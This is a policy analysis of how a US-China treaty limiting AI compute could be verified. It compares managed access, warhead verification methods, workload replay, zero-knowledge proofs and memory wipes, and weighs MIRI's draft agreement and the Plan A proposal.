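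Some of the steps could go much faster. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount, use and location of compute among what inspectors could verify now or soon. The first three steps might therefore take weeks, and visits could begin as soon as the host allowed them. Workload checks would be the slowest, since they depend on devices that Alexander expects to need one to two years of development. The United States may also be slower than its plans assume. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that private companies own the American laboratories and data centres, and that Congress and the courts could limit what a president promises.

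Disclosing quickly makes each step less useful as a test, because a government needs time to check one disclosure before making the next. Plan A would begin with a crude, rushed stopgap agreement and improve it later, as *Total research transparency would be nice* describes. But according to *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a pause that fails to reduce the risk can leave the world worse off, with less political will, a smaller lead for the countries that paused and more compute available for a later race.

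A temporary freeze on new chips would give a staged treaty more time and remove the leader's incentive to delay. Without a freeze, the leader adds more compute than its rival every month, so it benefits from prolonging each step once it has the weaker party's site list. But the freeze would also hold the weaker party at the original ratio until the first transfer, so Beijing would probably demand that transfer within weeks.

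## Can inspectors check a site without learning its secrets?

In the invented five-step schedule, site visits doubled the weaker party's loss and workload checks doubled the leader's. Part of each loss comes from exposing secrets unrelated to the treaty. Arms controllers have long tried to let inspectors answer one question at a site while learning as little else as possible. Under this approach, called managed access, the host may shield unrelated secrets but must still answer the inspectors' question.

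### Challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has the most detailed rules for inspecting a site while protecting its secrets. They govern challenge inspections, the short-notice visits that one member can demand of another. The host can't refuse, and the treaty's Executive Council can stop an inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty.

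The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors land. If it rejects the boundary that the accusing state has drawn around the site, it must propose a wider one within 24 hours of their arrival and bring them to it within 36 hours. The two sides then have up to 72 hours to agree on the boundary and on what the inspectors may enter. Meanwhile the inspectors can watch the exits and check departing vehicles. The host must let them in no later than 108 hours after they land, and they have 84 hours to finish.

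Inside the site, the host may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit sample analysis to checking for chemicals on the treaty's lists. It can also ask the inspectors to pick some rooms at random instead of entering them all. But a host that gives less than full access must make every reasonable effort to settle the suspicion some other way. It must also try to show that whatever it covered is unrelated to the suspicion, for example by lifting part of the cover.

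These rules would suit a chip count. A host could screen off neighbouring equipment and let inspectors choose which rows of chips to count. The rules would work poorly for workload checks, because logging off the computers would hide the workloads. The limit on chemical samples is a better model for those checks. A laboratory that reports only whether a sample contains a listed chemical doesn't reveal what else the factory makes, and a data-centre check could likewise report only whether a job broke a rule.

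The inspection timetable is a bigger problem. A chemical plant may leave traces that inspectors can detect in a sample after 108 hours, but a calculation leaves almost none once the operator clears the memory. The AI designs therefore record the work as it happens so that inspectors can check the record later.

### Why no state has requested one

As of June 2026, no state had invoked the procedure, according to *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang. AMC Insights blamed the need for one state to accuse another, but other features of the design probably add to states' reluctance. The accuser has to present its evidence, which may expose an intelligence source. If the inspectors find nothing, the suspect can claim to have been cleared, and a delay of more than four days makes it more likely that the inspectors will find nothing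 even when the suspicion is right.

States have also had milder options, such as first asking for clarification through the treaty organisation. When chemical weapons appeared in the Syrian war, the organisation sent special fact-finding missions, so no member had to demand a challenge inspection of another. Inspectors have also carried out thousands of routine inspections of declared chemical plants, which involve no accusation.

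The managed-access rules for challenge inspections have worked only in exercises. Nobody knows whether a hostile host and a suspicious inspector would agree that the host had adequately explained a covered object. A compute treaty could rely on managed access with some confidence for routine visits to declared sites, but there is much less reason to expect the same rules to settle a dispute over a hidden site.

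### Measuring a warhead without seeing it

The problem is hardest for nuclear warheads. To confirm that a state has dismantled one, an inspector would have to examine an object whose design is among that state's most dangerous secrets. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also forbids nuclear-armed states from helping others acquire such weapons, so they can't just show foreign inspectors what is inside.

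Britain and Norway began working on this together in 2007. In June 2009 they rehearsed dismantling a bomb at Norwegian sites. Norway played the nuclear-armed state, Britain sent the inspectors, and a cobalt-60 source stood in for the plutonium. In December 2010 Britain hosted a second exercise, on managed access, with Norwegians as the inspectors.

Their main instrument was an information barrier. A detector measured gamma rays from the object, simple electronics compared the reading with an agreed standard, and the inspectors saw only a green or a red light. The two countries designed it jointly because a host building it alone might rig it to show green, and inspectors building it alone might include a way to keep the raw reading. The exercises suggested that inspectors from a state without nuclear weapons could follow an object through dismantlement using seals, cameras and a barrier of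 this kind. They did not show how to prove that the object had been a real weapon when the inspectors first saw it.

In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2014) proposed a method that avoids the electronics and lets the host prove that two objects are the same without revealing anything else about them. The host fires neutrons through each object at an array of detectors containing tiny droplets that turn into bubbles when neutrons hit them. The bubble counts would normally form a picture of the warhead, so the host preloads each detector with the bubbles that the genuine warhead will not produce.

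Suppose a genuine warhead would add 300 bubbles at one point on the detector, and the two sides have agreed on a total of 1,000. The host preloads about 700. If the object is genuine, the inspector counts about 1,000 there and everywhere else, so the picture is blank. If a substitute lets through enough neutrons for 400 bubbles, the count is about 1,100. Random variation in a count of 1,000 is only about 32, so the inspector can detect the difference. The preloaded number varies at random in the same way as a real count would, so the inspector learns nothing from the scatter either.

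The host might preload the detectors to suit a fake. To prevent this, the inspectors obtain a reference warhead they believe is genuine, perhaps by picking one from a deployed missile. The host prepares two sets of detectors that should be identical, and the inspectors decide at random which set goes with which warhead. A set rigged for the fake would give the wrong total on the genuine warhead, so a cheating host would fail half the time. Its chance of passing ten such tests would be about one in a thousand.

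The 2014 results came from computer simulations of a test object, in which the detectors showed when tungsten parts had been replaced with lead. In 2016 a team including Philippe and Glaser, who later designed the declaration escrow for North Korea, built a working version and used it to compare arrangements of steel and aluminium cubes. No state has used the method on a warhead under a treaty.

The secret in this scheme never enters an electronic device, so no one can steal it by hacking. AI inspectors can't copy this approach because a workload exists only inside electronics. They have to build on information barriers, which have a less encouraging record. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* mentions two American ones. CIVET ran jointly developed software on simple hardware, and TRIS used a custom circuit to compare radiation readings. Both showed inspectors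 a single verdict. The same draft concludes that three decades of nuclear research have failed to produce electronics that two rivals both trust, apart from extremely simple chips.

### Recording first, asking later

The draft avoids the need for any such device. Each side checks the same data on its own machines, and nothing leaves until they agree.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, apply this idea to the recording step. They would place a gateway on every wire between a cluster and the outside world. The gateway would hash all traffic and send inspectors only the hashes. Glass fibre splitters would give each side a copy of the same light signal, and the two sides would generate random numbers by a joint coin-flipping procedure. The gateway would also smooth out timing and tidy the headers of network messages,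 which could otherwise carry information the hashes don't capture. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

After the inspectors pick a random sample of hashes and the host produces the data behind them, someone has to check that the computation gives the recorded result. Either the inspectors' machines or the host's could re-run the work, or the host could supply a mathematical proof instead.

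### Re-running work on the inspectors' machines

Inspectors can establish more by controlling the machine than by any other method. They know exactly which program ran, and they can confirm that a given model and input produced a given output. They can then test the job against any rule that software can express, such as a rule about training or a list of approved models. They can also recheck old records as their software improves.

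The comparison works only if the second run matches the first exactly. AI chips add long lists of rounded numbers in parallel, and adding them in a different order gives a slightly different answer. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), by Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that these differences aren't random. An inspector can reproduce an output exactly if they know the chip model, the weights, how the host divided the model among its chips, the software versions and the number of requests the chips processed together. Only the number of requests changes while the model runs, and the host can log it as a single number. Cankaya demonstrated this in software on a model with four billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. According to MIRI, the inspectors don't need the same chips as the host.

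Exact repetition slows training more. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report a slowdown of 1.6 to 8.2 per cent for a model of seven billion parameters on eight H100s. With one common way of splitting very large models across chips, the existing settings for exact repetition cut the speed of communication between chips by 64 to 89 per cent.

Re-running jobs takes little compute because inspectors need only a sample. By one informal estimate, a replay system with 1 per cent of a data centre's chips could check one job in a thousand even if it ran ten times slower than the original. As with visits to declared sites, a larger fleet doesn't need a much larger sample. By the system overview's calculation, if 3,000 randomly chosen jobs all pass, inspectors can be 95 per cent confident that no more than 0.1 per cent of the work broke the rules.

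The inspectors' machines must read the host's weights, code and customer data, so the draft would keep those machines in a sealed room on the host's site. At least three separate groups of computers would work there, one trusted by the host, one by the inspecting side and one by a third party. All receive the same data, and a verdict leaves the room only if they agree. If nothing is wrong, the verdict contains only the hashes that the inspectors asked about. The host passes the outgoing signal through its own equipment, which removes any pattern hidden in the signal's timing or light.

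Some leakage would probably remain. For ordinary data halls, according to the draft, pushing hidden signals below about a thousand bits per second is far easier than removing them altogether. Because model weights are so large, leaking a model with a trillion one-byte parameters at that rate would take about 250 years, and still two and a half years if an engineer could compress the weights a hundredfold.

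Ideas are too short to be protected this way. A ten-page description of a better training method comes to perhaps 30,000 characters, or 240,000 bits. It would leak in four minutes, or in less than three days if the limit were one bit per second. Customer prompts and the purpose of a government's AI project can be shorter still. The draft therefore calls for a much stricter standard for the sealed room than for the data halls, and warns that even a few bits could matter there. The room might hold only three racks, so guarding it closely is practical. But a large treaty would need many such rooms, and each could fail.

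Each failed comparison could also reveal one bit, so the two sides would have to agree in advance how many failures to tolerate. A mismatch may mean cheating, a software fault or a cosmic ray that flipped a digit. The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with this kind of doubt by putting a duty on the host. The draft asks for a fixed series of steps, each disclosing more, that ends with a finding of either malice or error, but it doesn't say what the steps would be. They will be hard to write, because a host with a good excuse for every mismatch could wear the other side down, while inspectors who treated every fault as a breach would soon wreck the treaty.

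### Re-running work on the host's machines

The host could instead re-run the sample itself, so no foreign machine would handle its secrets. Inspectors would see only coded records and whether the new result matched the old one. They could not read the program, so they would have to judge each job by how much data and computing it needed.

*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, a 2026 paper, proposes a test of this kind. A workload is compartmentalized if it splits into many small jobs, each of which the host can reproduce from a fixed starting point with little data and little computing. Answering users' questions fits this definition because conversations don't depend on one another, but training a large model doesn't because each step builds on all the earlier ones. The paper argues that a data centre could not pass the test while running frontier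 training, even with a training method designed to pass it.

One of the developers informally estimates that a conversation of a million tokens, or word fragments, needs about two megabytes of input beyond the frozen model and code. Training on a trillion tokens would need a million times as much. Splitting the training into small steps wouldn't help much, because each step would have to start from the current state of the half-trained model, which is 10 to 20 terabytes for a large model. An input limit anywhere between two megabytes and ten terabytes would therefore separate such conversations from these training steps.

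This scheme could enforce a ban on large training runs very well, and those runs are the main worry when quotas are generous and breakout time is short. It can't show whether the host is running an approved model or using a permitted one for a forbidden purpose. Inspectors would learn the size and timing of the jobs, which would tell them something about how busy the site is. The scheme also depends on a trustworthy record of the traffic, so it needs gateways like the one Cankaya and colleagues describe. Nobody has yet published measurements of its cost at a working data centre.

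### Zero-knowledge proofs of AI work

A zero-knowledge proof would let inspectors confirm a job without re-running it and without any of their machines seeing the data. The host first commits to its model. When challenged, it produces a proof that this model turned the recorded input into the recorded output.

Making the proof takes far more computing than the job itself. In one informal 2026 test on very small models, it took over a million times as long as the original calculation. The best published system proved one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens in 803 seconds on a single Nvidia A100 chip, perhaps a few thousand times the normal duration. Part of the difference is that the small test reproduced the chip's exact rounding, whereas the faster system proves a close approximation in whole numbers, so its proof doesn't exactly match what the chips did.

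Proving only a random sample of requests keeps the amount of computation manageable. The system overview applies this approach to an example fleet of 200,000 chips that serves 17 billion requests a day.

| Chips making proofs | Share of the fleet | Most forbidden work that a day of passed checks leaves possible, 13-billion-parameter model | The same, for a model 100 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
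| 10 | 0.005% | 0.28% | 2.7% |
| 100 | 0.05% | 0.028% | 0.28% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 0.0028% | 0.028% |

These limits hold with 95 per cent confidence. With 100 chips making proofs, the share left in doubt equals the output of about 56 chips, too few to matter under any quota that governments are likely to discuss. The last column is an extrapolation that assumes the computing needed for a proof grows with the square root of the model's size. The developers of the 803-second system observed this only on much smaller models. If a proof took a million times as much computing as the work it checked, as in the informal test, a thousandth of a data centre's computing could check only one token in a billion. The person who ran the test still thought that might be enough, but had to raise an early estimate of the unverified data this would allow from gigabytes to tens of terabytes.

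*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports proving which model was run in milliseconds instead of minutes. The method relies on the observation that two models with clearly different outputs also differ in their internal activity, so a checker can look for statistical signs that another model was substituted. This would help a customer check whether a company ran the model it promised, but a treaty would also need the proof to hide the model's weights from inspectors.

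Most existing systems hide a model's weights but require the host to publish its architecture, such as the number and type of its layers, because the proof is built around it. This still exposes secrets, because architecture is the sort of short, valuable idea that a leading company would most want to protect. Researchers have found a way to hide the architecture for one older family of models, used mainly on images, revealing only each model's approximate size.

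Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want to extend proofs to training and also keep the architecture private. The developer would commit to its code, data and starting weights before the run, and publish hashes of intermediate results during it. Taps would record the traffic between machines. Auditors would then challenge random steps, and the developer would re-run each one and prove that the results matched the hashes. They estimate that this would add 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of a $100 million training run, mostly to make the run exactly repeatable, and that a first deployable version is about 36 months away.

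Baker and colleagues reported an earlier estimate that proving training would take about 500,000 times as much computation as the training itself. The new figure is much lower mainly because the developer would prove only a sample of the steps. It also leaves out the computation needed to make the proofs. All of this is a projection, and the design doesn't yet cover training by trial and error, runs spread over several data centres, or popular models that use only some of their parameters for each token. Developers are moving towards these methods, so the gaps matter more each year.

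### Clearing the memory

All three methods check only work that the host has recorded. To be sure that the chips did nothing else, inspectors could also require the host to overwrite a machine's memory with random numbers from time to time, so that no unfinished calculation survives. Checking the overwritten memory reveals none of its earlier content.

Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* reports early trials of a method for wiping a computer's memory. Inspectors send a short seed, from which the host computes enough numbers to fill the entire memory. The inspectors then ask for the numbers at random places and allow a millisecond for each reply, which is enough time to look a number up but not to recompute it. On a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, the method wiped more than 1,900 of 2,000 megabytes.

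Larger machines take longer to wipe. Based on tests on Nvidia H200 chips, the engineering firm Amodo Design estimates that one unit of Nvidia's newer GB200 system would take 43 minutes, excluding the disks. Wiping daily would take up 3 per cent of a machine's time. Disks take much longer. Filling a single one-terabyte drive took about an hour and 35 minutes, and the firm expects a system with 15 terabytes to take over 24 hours. A data centre could avoid most of that delay by keeping the disks outside the machines it has to wipe, though nobody has tried such a layout for this purpose.

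### Whose secrets each method protects

| Method | What a passed check shows | What the other side might still learn | Cost | State of development in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors' machines | Which model did the work, and whether it followed the rules | Short secrets, through small leaks | About 1% of chips (informal estimate), plus guarded rooms | Exact replay shown on a small model; sealed rooms exist only on paper |
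| Host's machines | That the work did not include a large training run | Size and timing of jobs | Not measured | Theory |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | That the committed model did the work | Often the architecture | Thousands to a million times the work for each job checked | Works for models of up to 13 billion parameters; training only proposed |
| Memory wipes | That no earlier data remains, apart from a small reserve | Almost nothing | Tens of minutes, or over a day with disks | Laboratory tests |

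The United States would gain most from all three ways of checking workloads, because its companies probably have the better algorithms. Using the inspectors' machines would protect American weights but leave ideas exposed to any small leak, so a company that expects leaked ideas to end its lead would have little reason to accept those machines. Re-running workloads on the host's machines would remove nearly all of that risk, as would proofs once they can hide the architecture.

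China would also keep its code and the purposes of its government's AI projects secret. Exact replay would still worry China because it requires knowing the chip model. If the sealed room leaked even a few bits, Washington might learn which restricted chips were at the site. A proof could hide the chip model, but only if its designers set out to do so.

All of these methods need people and equipment inside the host's buildings. The system overview calls for continuous monitoring of who enters a data centre and which devices they touch, sensors for radio and sound, guarded cables and perhaps guards from several countries. Even the training proofs work best with taps that the auditors own. An American cloud company would find this a nuisance and an added security risk, but Beijing would have to accept a permanent foreign presence at sites that the state may control, which is probably most of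 what it would lose through transparency.

In the earlier invented example, a device that hid code and weights helped the United States much more than China. The 2026 designs could help China even less, because they protect data by adding to the physical monitoring. They would still make it easier for Washington to offer the checks it asks for, since an American president could let Chinese inspectors query American data centres without handing over the algorithms. Older managed access, which uses screens, randomly chosen rooms and short visits, helps China more because it limits what foreigners see on site.

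## What do published treaty drafts and the two governments propose?

The two fullest published plans for limiting AI compute both depend on deep inspection, but neither gives a country a larger quota for accepting more of it. The draft agreement that MIRI published in November 2025 lets a state keep its chips as long as inspectors can watch them. The AI Futures Project's Plan A, from July 2026, allows more compute when outsiders can see more of how it is used, but it applies this rule to the world as a whole, not to each country.

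### MIRI's draft: inspected chips and no quotas

Scher and colleagues want to postpone artificial superintelligence, possibly for decades. Their draft therefore limits the size of each training run, with the same limits for every country.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No report or approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Needs advance approval, under monitoring |
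| Above 10²⁴ | Forbidden |
| Further training of a finished model, above 10²³ | Forbidden |

The draft's limits are low enough that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about three times the forbidden amount of compute. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had passed that amount. Companies could go on running those models. The draft restricts further training rather than use, because developers have published the weights of many of the models and no treaty could stop people from using them. A technical body could grant exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine.

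Each state would have 120 days to move every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents into a declared facility. The staged version of the agreement gives the smallest clusters two years. Each state would register the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of its chips, and update the register every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval, and a broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a larger building and use them remotely. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would be affected. A cluster of that size could perform 10²² operations in about a week.

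An Executive Council would govern the agreement. At first its only members would be the United States and China, and each could veto any decision. The technical body would monitor declared sites continuously with inspectors, cameras, power and network measurements, and re-runs of declared jobs. If it judged these methods too weak at a site, the host would have to switch off the chips there. Each training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from both American and Chinese on-site inspectors, so either country could block the other's medium-sized runs.

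National quotas would do little to enforce limits this low. A site with 100,000 H100s, running at a third of full speed, would pass 10²⁴ operations in about eight hours, and both countries would have far more chips than that even if one had ten times as many as the other. Inspectors would have to know what the chips were doing at all times. Scher and colleagues concede that leaving the chips in place may give too little warning of a breakout. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them might extend the warning to a decade or more. They would keep the chips and factories because existing AI is useful, and they rely on strong verification and a willingness to enforce the rules to make up for the shorter warning.

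The draft rewards states for accepting monitoring, but a member that admitted inspectors more freely than the rules required would get nothing extra. A state that accepts monitoring may keep using its chips and buy more from other members, with approval presumed, while sales to states outside the treaty are presumed refused. Scher and colleagues describe this as an incentive for any country to join. It would be a large concession to China, since it would undo much of the present American system of export controls on chips. Sales of chip-making machines would still need the agreement of both governments, so the United States could keep China from buying the equipment to make its own advanced chips.

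The draft's closest equivalent to a quota is a possible limit on how many AI chips factories make each year. The limit would let members replace old chips and expand modestly, but not stockpile enough to leave the agreement and race ahead. The draft doesn't divide this output between countries. Because the Executive Council acts only by consensus, a dispute over the division would leave production unlimited. That would favor whichever side could make or buy more chips, currently the United States.

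### What the draft concedes about the lead and about secrets

Scher and colleagues say their agreement would cede the American lead in AI and could leak sensitive information. They accept both because they think racing towards superintelligence is worse. They also think the lead is short. They estimate that if the United States paused and China did not, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months.

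The draft protects a company's data better than its training methods. Inspectors could not take data or storage devices out of a training facility, and the host would supervise and log their access to the training data. But the operator would have to show them all its training code, and they could remember the methods they saw. Monitored runs could use only methods on an approved list, so a company that invented a better one would have to disclose it to the technical body before using it at that scale.

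The ban on some kinds of research would open companies to further inspection. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, though the home government might sit in, and could place auditors inside organisations that once did frontier work. Much of this is level 5 on the five-level scale of inspection depth, where American companies probably have more to lose than Chinese ones.

For military and intelligence sites, the draft allows lighter inspections, with more automated monitoring and less physical access for foreign inspectors. This would probably help China most, because much of its burden from transparency comes from admitting foreigners to state buildings. It would therefore narrow the gap between the two countries' burdens without compensation. Scher and colleagues warn that different rules for different sites might look unfair and so weaken support for the agreement.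 The leader would also worry that a rival would do forbidden work at the sites with the lightest inspections.

### Plan A: more compute where more is visible

Plan A would let compute keep growing. In *Introducing Plan A*, the AI Futures Project expects the two governments to find 98.5 per cent of existing chips and move them to data centres that both sides could audit, which it calls "whitesites". The remaining 1.5 per cent would be about 300,000 of today's 20 million H100-equivalents. The project calculates that a secret programme with that share would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion.

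Both countries would observe the same limit on how capable AI systems may become, and would raise it together. Alexander thinks this would attract China, which is losing the race and would do better with an enforced tie. His account of the deal contains no national quotas. The figures behind Davidson's critique, however, imply a split, with the ratio between the leader and the other country falling from 10 before the deal to 1.75 in 2040. This narrower lead comes with very deep inspection, but the figures describe how the scenario unfolds rather than proposed quotas.

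A country with more chips would have an advantage even if both countries had equally capable AI systems, because it could run more copies. Alexander gives the example of an American economy growing by 150 per cent a year and a Chinese one growing by 100 per cent. If the two started level, the American economy would be about nine times as large after ten years. The plan would confine the fastest growth to special zones that all sides monitor. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), a summary of a podcast interview, adds that countries would hold growth to one doubling a year by trading permits for compute under a cap.

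Tradable permits would give compute a price, which would help negotiators, who otherwise have to guess what a point of quota is worth to the other side. Countries would still have to agree on how many permits each receives at the start, which is the same dispute as the one over quotas. Rodriguez and Cox give no rule for that allocation.

The plan links compute to visibility most clearly on the privacy of AI users. The critical essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* reports three worldwide caps on the compute that serves them.

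| What providers promise about users' conversations | Worldwide cap, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| To keep no record | 100,000 |
| To keep no record, with some probability | 100 million |
| Nothing | 100 billion |

Each step down the table allows a thousand times as much compute in exchange for less secrecy. Negotiators could apply the same principle to countries, so that a government could hold a small amount of uninspected compute and a far larger amount that anyone can inspect. Plan A's caps don't distinguish between countries.

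The essay objects that optical taps would let governments read almost everything people do with AI, and that nothing in the plan would make them keep the promise of privacy. A co-author of the plan replied that the plan would still work if a much larger share of use were private. If so, the caps are negotiable, and the plan depends less on this depth of inspection than the table suggests.

### Publishing the research

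Plan A proposes making frontier research public. Companies would have to publish their model architectures, their training methods and what goes on in the data centres where they train, while data centres that serve customers would stay private. Rodriguez and Cox list the expected benefits as faster safety research, the exposure of dangerous practices and hidden biases, and agreements that are easier to enforce.

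Publication would also reduce each side's losses from inspection, since inspectors can't steal a method that anyone can read. In the earlier invented example, the United States lost 7 units from workload inspections and China lost 5, and a device that hid code and weights cut these losses to 1 and 4. If publication had the same effect, the United States would again lose 1 unit from inspection, but its companies would already have given away the secrets that the device protects, which account for the other 6. China would receive the better algorithms and still bear most of its political losses, which come from having foreigners in its buildings. Publication therefore serves partly as compensation from the leader to the weaker party, in ideas instead of chips.

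Readers of the AI Futures Project's announcement questioned whether publication would work as intended. One feared that new methods would make existing open-weight models dangerous. Another imagined an Indian company publishing a paper too vague for outsiders to reproduce its method. In this scenario, a small American agency spends months deciding whether to complain, and by then rivals have copied it. The same reader doubted that regulators could slow research by more than half and preferred dismantling the factories that make advanced chips. One of the plan's authors replied that this option might be as good as Plan A, but that a secret project with 100,000 chips would then matter much more.

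In the same discussion, a reader proposed instead that Chinese officials and researchers work permanently inside American laboratories, and Americans inside Chinese ones, with severe penalties for passing on what they learned. Each government, but not the public, would see the other's work. Another reader objected that both governments would then know the most efficient methods and could run them in secret. Publishing the research carries the same risk, but it also helps independent researchers notice when something is wrong.

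### Who decides when the two sides disagree?

The first main objection to Plan A is that it has no procedure for making decisions. In the scenario, a Chinese company finds a way in 2031 for AI systems to keep learning while people use them. Chinese regulators think it is safe, but American regulators want a ban. The two presidents shout and threaten until Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too. The same essay argues that an agreement is supposed to replace this kind of contest with rules, as the World Trade Organization's system for settling disputes does. It says Plan A lacks a procedure because a two-member agreement has nobody to break a tie, and neither government would want to give other countries the deciding vote.

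The author who replied said that the team had debated how much structure to add and would gladly adopt a better design if someone offered one. The critic answered that governments would hesitate to sign without more structure, because the plan leaves each side able to destroy the other's compute. Radar can show that missiles are in the air, but experts could disagree about whether an advance in AI was dangerous. A government could also use the threat of destroying compute for other purposes. If China's economy came to depend less on AI chips than America's, China might gain from destroying both countries' stocks. The country with more compute would then be more vulnerable, which would make its larger quota less useful.

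MIRI's draft has a procedure, but the two governments can deadlock it. If they do, a training run that needs approval doesn't go ahead, and a proposed change to the rules fails. A treaty that exchanged quota for inspection access would need similar defaults, for instance that inspections continue and no further quota changes hands while the parties dispute a chip count. Without them, either side could gain by prolonging the dispute.

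### Visibility is not agreement

The second main objection, from Friedman, concerns relative power. Both countries may fear uncontrolled AI and still disagree over who keeps the lead and who inspects military sites. To win China over, Plan A offers it American algorithms, time to catch up and a place near the frontier. These are the concessions Washington is least likely to accept. But a deal that kept a decisive American advantage would look to Beijing like containment. Better verification can't produce a deal if no division of the benefits suits both sides.

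In the terms of the earlier model, Friedman claims that the most the leader will concede is less than the least the weaker party will accept. Neither he nor anyone else has measured these amounts. He adds that Chinese leaders might understand the dangers and still prefer weaker AI that they control. The critical essay similarly argues that China, which leads in batteries, industrial robots and electricity, may not believe that a gap of about eight months in AI threatens it. The author who replied accepted that this would weaken China's reason to sign, but thought it would give the United States more reason to want a deal.

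Friedman also doubts that verification can remove the need for trust. The parties would have to trust the initial declarations of compute, the monitoring equipment and the bodies that settle disputes. He reports that, by the project's own assessment, many of the necessary systems don't exist yet, although the scenario covers about 99 per cent of the world's AI compute within roughly three years. He also objects to the plan's proposal to put new American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where a rival could destroy them without starting a war. Mongolia and Canada have interests of their own, and a government that feared losing its data centres in a crisis might act first.

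Friedman reports that the project's authors put the likelihood of their plan at 3 to 15 per cent, and Rodriguez and Cox put the range for Plan A or something like it at 5 to 20 per cent. The project's authors also expect about a 48 per cent chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. In the earlier example based on the Iran deal, a weaker party that made all its concessions at the start refused the leader's best offer once the risk of the leader leaving passed one in seven. That risk is not the same as the risk of collapse or impairment, but a government that expected nearly even odds of collapse would want a lot in return for any concession it could not reverse.

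The AI Futures Project calls Plan A a recommendation, not a prediction, so a low chance of adoption doesn't by itself count against it. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the plan, told Rodriguez that the United States should now regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. He thinks Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress, so slowing the United States would also slow China. This order would avoid asking Congress and Beijing for everything at once. But if the United States slowed down before negotiating, it would have less to offer China in exchange for inspection access.

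Friedman would build up an agreement in layers, with narrow obligations, limited inspections, concessions that either side can reverse, and outside help in settling disputes. The measures he thinks worthwhile include managed access to declared civilian data centres and conditional relief from export controls. Linking the two would come close to exchanging compute for access, and the relief could stop if the access did. However, he lists them separately and attaches no amounts to either.

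### Other proposals

No other draft from 2025 or 2026 appears to set national shares of compute according to how much inspection each state allows. Verification research mostly designs the checks and leaves the shares to negotiators. Some American advice instead favors extending the American lead over China. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* recommends this to buy time and increase American leverage, and also recommends speeding up tools for verifying agreements between governments that distrust each other. A longer lead would give Washington more to trade, but Beijing would have reason to see verification tools developed alongside that effort as part of the same competition.

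No Chinese draft of a compute treaty appears to be public either. A Chinese negotiator who shared the Fudan scholars' objections to one-way transparency might accept mutual checks of declared totals, but would initially be far from accepting the continuous foreign presence in both American plans.

### What the two governments have done

Trump and Xi met in May and September 2026, and neither summit produced a limit on compute. The September summit led to the Super Intelligence Dialogue and the incident channel. Analysts at War on the Rocks, rather than either government, classed these as confidence-building measures.

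The American side has said that chip export controls were not on the agenda of the AI talks. Someone may still have raised them, but later events are consistent with the statement. In November 2026 the Commerce Department unilaterally tightened its rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies. MacCarthy and Schonander had recommended keeping export controls out of the talks, though doing so leaves Washington with less to offer in exchange for inspection.

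VOA reported that the two presidents later agreed on human control of military AI. That agreement gives inspectors nothing to check, because it is unwritten and concerns the use of weapons, not the number of chips. If talks turned to compute, Beijing's restrictions on H200 imports suggest it might not ask for a larger allowance of American chips.
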